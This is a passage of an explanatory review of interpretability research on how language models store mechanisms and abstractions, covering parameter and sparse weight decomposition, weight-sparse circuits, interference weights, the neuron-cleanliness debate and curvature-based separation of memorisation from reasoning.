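Bushnaq and colleagues also traced predictions through all four layers. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for a small set of pieces that preserves this prediction, using two tests. The gentler one removed all the other pieces at once. The stricter one also required the prediction to survive random masks and an adversary. The gentler test gave a circuit of six pieces and the stricter one a circuit of 150. The probability of "her" under each kind of mask was:

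| Circuit | Other pieces removed | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two paths. One carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer. Removing the last piece of this path from the complete model changes its top prediction to "his". The other path responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. The six pieces also give the right prediction for "The lady lost".

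The six pieces alone give "her" a higher probability than the complete model does, because the complete model also contains pieces that favour other words. A circuit that leaves those pieces out can produce the right word without showing how the model arrives at a probability of 0.586.

A second example shows how a lenient test can miss an important component. The model completes "<u,v" with ">" at a probability of 0.547, and the stricter search found a circuit of 158 pieces for this task. The researchers then removed the pieces through which the second layer's attention writes its output at "v". In the complete model, this lowered the probability of ">" to 0.015. In the circuit with all other pieces absent, the same removal left the probability at about 1. With adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the complete model's result.

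Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research on circuits, which usually alters everything outside a proposed circuit in only one way. For instance, the researchers who studied the logic puzzle froze the heads outside their 13-head circuit in only one way, and a search over other ways might have overturned their result.

An adversary can also be too strict. Suppose 100 mechanisms that the model isn't using each add a little noise to the score of an answer, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. The noise cancels out, but an adversary that removes the 50 negative contributions raises the score by 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluated the whole decomposition, they limited this problem by making the adversary use the same masks for a whole batch of text, so that it could exploit only systematic faults. Sharing masks offers little protection when the test uses a single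 sentence, as in the princess example. The collapse of the six-piece circuit is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though the larger circuit survived the same search fairly well. The bracket example is more convincing because it compares the circuit with the behavior of the complete model. The researchers leave open how well a good decomposition should resist an adversary.

They also edited a piece that responds to the beginnings of emoticons such as ":)". They picked emoticons because a few pieces seemed to be involved in nothing else. Changing the direction the piece writes made the model complete emoticons as ":o", a surprised face. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects than the edit, but fine-tuning on only ten examples had more side effects on text in general.

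### Decomposing only the relevant part

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computing power. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, an ICML workshop paper, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the mechanisms that matter for inputs they choose. They split the weights into small pieces and a remainder, and train on the chosen inputs and ordinary text together. On the chosen inputs, the small pieces must account for the model's predictions even when an adversary removes some or all of the remainder. On ordinary text, the remainder stays in place and comes to contain every mechanism that the chosen inputs don't use.

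In the same four-layer model, they used the method to find the mechanisms for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7 percent of the computation of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 pieces. A model made of only these pieces predicted CSS fairly well but failed on other programming languages and on English. One piece responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python, so this piece is not a general mechanism for indentation.

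Vigouroux and Sharkey then studied a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting its token matrix. It had learned that "import numpy as" continues with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", two common lines of Python. Targeted decomposition found 248 pieces for the two lines. Removing the pieces specific to one line erased that line's completion with almost no effect on other text. They also swapped the directions that two pairs of pieces write. The model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and its predictions for most other tokens hardly changed. This is strong evidence for the pieces, because training had not optimised them for such swaps. When they decomposed the model without ordinary text, removing any of the resulting pieces badly disrupted its other predictions.

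However, the pieces depend on the chosen inputs. For the same two lines of Python, the targeted method found 77 pieces in the four-layer model, while the full decomposition marked at least 1,708 as important. This is partly because the targeted method can merge two pieces that always respond together, with constant strength, on the chosen inputs.

### Sparse weight decomposition

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, published in August, avoid most of the training. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two matrices, P and Q, that consist largely of zeros:

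minimise the average of ‖hW − hPQ‖², with at most K nonzero numbers in P and Q

where h is an activation vector that enters the matrix. Each column of P, together with the matching row of Q, forms a unit that reads from a few positions in the vector and writes to a few others. To match other methods in reproducing a model's predictions, this one needed less than 1 percent as much data.

Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time in several models, the largest of which was Qwen3.5-27B, and looked for circuits for tasks such as choosing a pronoun or choosing a number greater than the one in the prompt. Their circuits needed fewer connections than those of competing methods. In GPT-2 Small, four of the six units they examined closely in the circuit for greater numbers responded to numbers, quantities or measurements. They also replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in that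 model, but the errors accumulated, so they retrained the nonzero numbers, which reduced the loss from 3.90 to 3.44.

The split with the fewest connections doesn't always use the fewest pieces per input. In the small example, A and B have eight nonzero numbers between them, four in the directions they read and four in the directions they write. The split into columns has only six, so a method that counts connections would choose it, even though every input then needs both pieces. Yan and colleagues also test a circuit by holding all other units at their average activations, a gentle test of the kind that the adversarial results call into question. They acknowledge that the units are not unique and can change with the data and the number of connections allowed.

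### Whether anyone has isolated an abstraction used in reasoning

No one has yet used these methods to isolate an abstraction that a model uses in multi-step reasoning. The clearest results concern pronouns, emoticons, web code and two lines of Python. The circuit that closes brackets comes closest, because it combines two operations in sequence. Attention in the second layer brings information about an open bracket to the current position, which activates a third-layer query that specifically matches opening symbols. Without the third layer's output, the model still predicts some kind of closing bracket but no longer favours ">". But both operations happen in a single forward pass of a very small model, and nobody has shown that they contribute to solving a problem.

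Scale is the most obvious obstacle. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the shared adder, has more than 90 times as many parameters as the part of the 12-layer model that Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed. Researchers have applied sparse weight decomposition to larger models, but only one matrix at a time.

A second limit would remain even with larger computers. These methods can separate two mechanisms only if some inputs use one without the other. If a model converted every sum to a clock time, a decomposition could not separate the addition from the conversion. Llama also adds plain numbers without converting them, so a decomposition of Llama should separate the two. This gives a useful rule for deciding how large an abstraction is, but the answer depends on the inputs one considers.

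Duplicate mechanisms cause the opposite problem. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network to copy a number in two ways, either of which was enough on its own. Because the method favours using few pieces, it left many pieces of the duplicate mechanisms in the remainder. A researcher who found and removed one addition mechanism from a model might therefore discover that the model could still add.

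The results also vary between runs. Two full decompositions of the four-layer model from different random starting points had an average similarity of about 0.5 between matching pieces, where 1 would mean identical directions. Some of this variation is harmless, since pieces that always work together can divide the work in many ways. Still, the variation is a reason to be careful about calling any single piece a mechanism of the model.

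The most direct test would be a targeted decomposition of Llama on plain sums and calendar questions. If the model has one adder, the same pieces should be important for computing 6 + 8 and for finding the month six months after August. Removing them should harm both tasks, and changing their output so that every sum is one too high should also move the calendar answers forward by a month. Success would isolate the abstraction that the model applies, but not the pieces that determine whether 14 stays a number or becomes February, which are the ones that matter for selection.

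## Other evidence on where reasoning is stored

Parameter decomposition takes apart a model that has already been trained. Other researchers have trained models that are easier to take apart, studied single weights and neurons, or removed many weights at once to see which abilities remain. Their results bear on three possible answers to where a model stores its abstractions. Each abstraction could have its own circuit, which a researcher could remove without harming anything else. Circuits could share weights and neurons, so that damaging one would also damage others. Or an abstraction could have no fixed location, because the model assembles it from different components on different inputs.

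### Models with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to train models to have separate circuits. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

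They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the circuit, the smallest set of units that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. A circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right completion a probability of about 0.86. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit from the full model made it much worse at the task, so the model needed those units.

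The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron responds to an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the "either kind" signal to find the opening mark and copies the "double or single" signal from it. These components have 41 connections in all, 32 of which are not used for this task.

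A circuit for closing Python lists shows how such detail can help predict a model's errors. A list inside another list ends with two closing brackets, so the model has to choose between "]" and "]]". The circuit averages an open-bracket signal over all the preceding text, and a later head triggers "]]" if the average passes a threshold. In an invented example with a threshold of 0.07, a nested list with 2 open brackets in 20 tokens averages 0.10 and ends correctly, but the same list at 40 tokens averages 0.05 and ends with one bracket too few.

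Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then found it in the complete model. They also predicted that an unmatched bracket in a comment would make the model close a flat list with two brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. Someone who had seen only the model's correct answers might have concluded that it counts brackets, but its rule works only for lists of ordinary length.

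The circuit closest to a chain of reasoning keeps track of a variable's type. Code that adds to a variable called "current" should use ".add" if the variable was set to an empty set and "+=" if it was set to an empty string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigns the value. When the name appears again, a head two layers later uses it to find that place and copies back the type. The later head can find the right place only because the earlier one copied the name there, so the circuit selects information in two dependent steps.

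The method does not scale well because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They have tried to apply the method to an existing four-layer dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with simple maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the "double or single" signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect.

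Circuits for harder tasks are also less separate from the rest of the network. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to it, and minor components that Gao and colleagues left out of their account have another 1,217. They acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may also be used for other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has one describable use across all the text a model handles. They set the weight to zero, noted where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function to identify when the weight matters.

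To score a description, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the description held:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

They calculated a second figure, the inverse, by restoring the weight everywhere except at those places. A weight passed if the recovery was at least 0.75, the inverse was at most 0.25, and the description applied to no more than half the text. In Gao and colleagues' code model, removing one weight raised the average loss by 0.00042. Restoring it only at the words "import" and "from" reversed the whole increase, and restoring it everywhere else reversed none of it, so this weight passed.

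The share of nonzero weights that passed depended on how strictly the researchers tested. They scored each description on the text it came from, then on new text, and finally on ten further samples, where the average had to be reliably high:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
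| Dense, trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's summary gives the share in sparse models as 12 to 31 percent, which is higher than the strictest count. The rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions. The four models ranked in the same order in every check, so the evidence for the advantage of sparse models is stronger than the evidence for any one percentage.

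Most descriptions concerned a single token or its immediate neighbour, and none involved tracking anything across a passage. In one neuron that responds to numbers, separate input weights handled one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Descriptions like these identify when a weight matters but not what it computes. For example, a weight that helped to add a duration to a time might be described only as "matters at numbers".

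### Large connections that do no useful work

Even a large connection in a dense model may have no function because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. For example, if three concepts share a two-dimensional vector, the largest angle that can separate every pair of their directions is 120 degrees. At that angle, a component that writes one concept with strength 1 also writes −0.5 of each of the others, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. These extra connections serve no function and result only from the lack of dimensions.

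Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic found and measured such connections in a trained model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). Their transformer had one layer, 2.9 million weights, and vectors of 256 numbers for a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They calculated about 331 million "virtual weights", which measure how strongly each token, position and feature affects every other unit and every possible next token through those vectors.

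One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model has to finish by writing "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to the next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

Turner, Wu and Batson judged each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness is how far it moves the predictions in either direction:

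effectiveness = ½ · average of Var(a)

where a lists what the weight adds to each token's score, and the variance weighs each token by its probability. If a weight adds an amount s to the score of one token with probability p, this comes to ½ · s² · p · (1 − p). A push of 3 on a token with a probability of 0.0001 therefore has an effectiveness of about 0.00045, while a push of 1 on a token with a probability of 0.3 has one of 0.105, more than 200 times as much. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is large but ineffective for this reason, since other parts of the model make "utions" very unlikely.

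Removing the least effective 70 percent of the virtual weights raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful. Weights of intermediate effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful, and only measuring the loss could separate them. In a random sample, 47.6 percent of weights helped on average. By one estimate, 2.4 percent of the virtual weights would preserve 90 percent of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million connections in a one-layer model.

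These findings limit what anyone can learn by reading weights directly. A strong connection between a component for times of day and one for adding could be a step in solving the train question or a side effect of packing. Turner, Wu and Batson also cite Drori, who repeated the sparse training and found that the resulting circuits could be small and readable but still misrepresent the model's computation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that holding the other units at their averages is an imperfect test. It resembles the gentle tests that missed important pieces in the bracket example of Bushnaq and colleagues.

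### Whether single neurons are already clean

Researchers turned to sparse training and learned features largely because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that this was mostly a misreading, rejecting a view he had helped to establish. One standard example of a neuron thought to mix concepts, from an early image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

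In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main function, 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He attributes most of the apparent mixing to functions that broadened during training, which he calls recursive generalisation. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

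These percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several. Cammarata says that the figure changes with the threshold for weak activations and that people shouldn't rely on it too heavily.

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023. He now judges that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. The more widely repeated jump from 1.7 to 90 percent is not a like-for-like comparison because the two figures come from different models and different measures, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*.

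Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its example neurons still seem to have mixed meanings. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that understanding part of a neuron's behavior does not guarantee understanding how it behaves in combination with others.

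Two later studies used experiments that depend less on a reader's judgement. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion to Cammarata's essay, the researchers blanked the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each forward pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent, so a small minority of strong activations accounts for most of what its neurons do on a given input. The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a second model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, though the task was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. Simulating the neurons from their descriptions repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from blanking them. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely mixed.

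In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it respond. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron adds the word "John" when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to two unrelated subjects but adds the same word for both. In their sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

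That neuron only supplies the name and stores neither fact about John. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons mostly represent related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread over many parts, each of which a person could understand.

The same applies to abstractions such as addition in Llama, which takes a group of neurons. Even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, researchers would still have to find which ones work together and whether the same group serves several tasks. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) studies both questions. It builds on earlier findings that some neuron groups carry intermediate results in multi-step questions and that models reuse some groups across tasks.

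### Separating memorised text from general procedures

Researchers can also start from a kind of ability and ask which weights it depends on. In a post on the ingredients of reasoning, Yao Fu (2024) suggested that a model contains both memorisation circuits and reasoning circuits, and that a reasoning circuit has the same structure as the problem it solves. He admitted that he lacked concrete evidence for this. In one of his examples, John gives half of his three 150-gram apples to Mary, who already has two 200-gram apples. The matching circuit would separately work out the weight of the apples John gives (225 grams) and the weight of Mary's own apples (400 grams), then add them to get 625 grams. Fu guessed that one forward pass could handle a graph with about 10 to 100 nodes and connections.

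*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), by Merullo and others, offers a way to pull the two apart. It relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move. Near the end of training, moving the weights a distance d in some direction raises the loss by about

½ · c · d²

where c is the curvature in that direction. Suppose that one memorised passage depends on a direction with a curvature of 20, and that 9,999 other passages ignore it. Its average curvature is 0.002. A direction that every passage uses with a curvature of 2 has an average of 2, a thousand times higher. Each memorised passage is very sensitive to its own direction, but averaging over a lot of text makes those directions look flat, while shared ones stay sharp.

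The researchers split weight matrices into components, ranked them by average curvature and removed the flattest. The edited models recited much less of their training text. In one example, given a page of Spanish verbs, the original model conjugated "considerar" as "considero, consideras". The edited model also began with "considerar" but then switched to "estudiar", another verb. After an existing method for making models forget was applied instead, the model produced only "measure measure measure" for the same prompt.

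The edit preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer factual questions when the prompt contained the fact, but it worsened arithmetic and the recall of facts from the weights. Merullo and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and factual recall rely on specialised directions in the weights, whether or not the model has memorised the particular question.

The method ranks components by how much ordinary text depends on them, not by how general a rule they implement, so its results do not show that arithmetic is just memorised. Few sentences require a sum, so even a general adder would have low average curvature and might be removed along with the memorised passages. Llama's shared adder may be such a case, since it has no obvious use in most prose. Measuring curvature on a mixture of sums and calendar questions would help settle this, because an adder used for all of them should rank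 high, while a memorised sum should not.

Some difference in the weights must still explain why arithmetic was lost and logic survived. At least some of the components needed for logical problems must also be used all the time for ordinary text, perhaps because reading almost anything requires following "if", "not" and "all". Those components would be hard to remove without also damaging the processing of ordinary text.

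In 2024, Ruis and colleagues studied the same division through training data, but they examined where a procedure comes from rather than where it is stored. The documents that shaped a model's arithmetic could have changed weights anywhere in the network. Later work on Llama's adder and on Li and Webb's small networks also did not trace a procedure from particular documents to particular weights.

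### One matrix in every attention layer

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, propose a much broader location for reasoning. They hypothesise that a well-trained model's reasoning ability comes mainly from the output projection, the matrix that combines the results of a layer's attention heads and writes them into the residual stream, and that the other parts of the model contribute more to fluent conversation. They base this on a set of diagnostic tools called Stethoscope for Networks, and describe some of their evidence as circumstantial.

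Every layer has an output projection, so the claim covers a large part of the model. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, these matrices contain about 537 million weights. Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't separate one abstraction from another, because clock addition and the rule for "or" would both depend on the same matrices.

The hypothesis also does not explain either half of the choice definition well. The output projection only affects what happens to information after a head has found it, so it cannot explain how the rule-locating heads in the logic puzzle found the right rule. The clearest problem for application is that Llama does addition in a feed-forward layer, which is not part of attention.

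A weaker version is more plausible. If reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, as Venhoff and colleagues concluded, then changing how attention heads write into the residual stream could be enough to trigger them. The output projection would then be a good place to look for what reasoning training changes, but the operations themselves could be stored anywhere in the model.

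### Separate circuits, shared parts or no fixed place

Removing a supposed circuit for addition should have different effects depending on how the model stores addition. If the circuit is separate, the model should lose the ability to add but keep its other abilities. If the circuit shares parts with others, some unrelated abilities should suffer too. If addition has no fixed place, the model should still be able to add.

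The quotation-mark circuit comes closest to being separate, but Gao and colleagues got it by forcing nearly all the weights to zero. Among models of the same size, those with more zeros had simpler circuits but made worse predictions. This is some evidence that circuits in ordinary models overlap because overlapping fits more into the model, in which case the interference weights would be one of the drawbacks.

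Redundancy is the main support for the idea that an abstraction has no fixed place in a model. Models can often compensate for the loss of a component, and they can still recall facts after several neurons are changed. But the weights are the same for every input, so a mechanism with several copies is still stored in fixed places. To show that addition has no fixed place, a researcher would have to find that the model adds with different components for different inputs and that nothing connects those components. Sun's separate families of long and short sums are only partial evidence of this.

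Shared structure fits the most evidence, including Llama's use of one adder for sums, calendars and clocks. Models also share parts that aren't specific to any one procedure, such as the neuron that writes "John". It is less clear how much circuits overlap in the largest models, because most of these experiments used small ones. Cammarata reports that smaller image models have one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions have separate neurons for specific cars. Gao and colleagues likewise found that a wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had simpler circuits and made better predictions.

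A model with more capacity might therefore be easier to divide into parts, but the parts could also be narrower. A researcher might cleanly isolate several special-purpose adders in a larger model, while a smaller model would have had one general adder entangled with other mechanisms.
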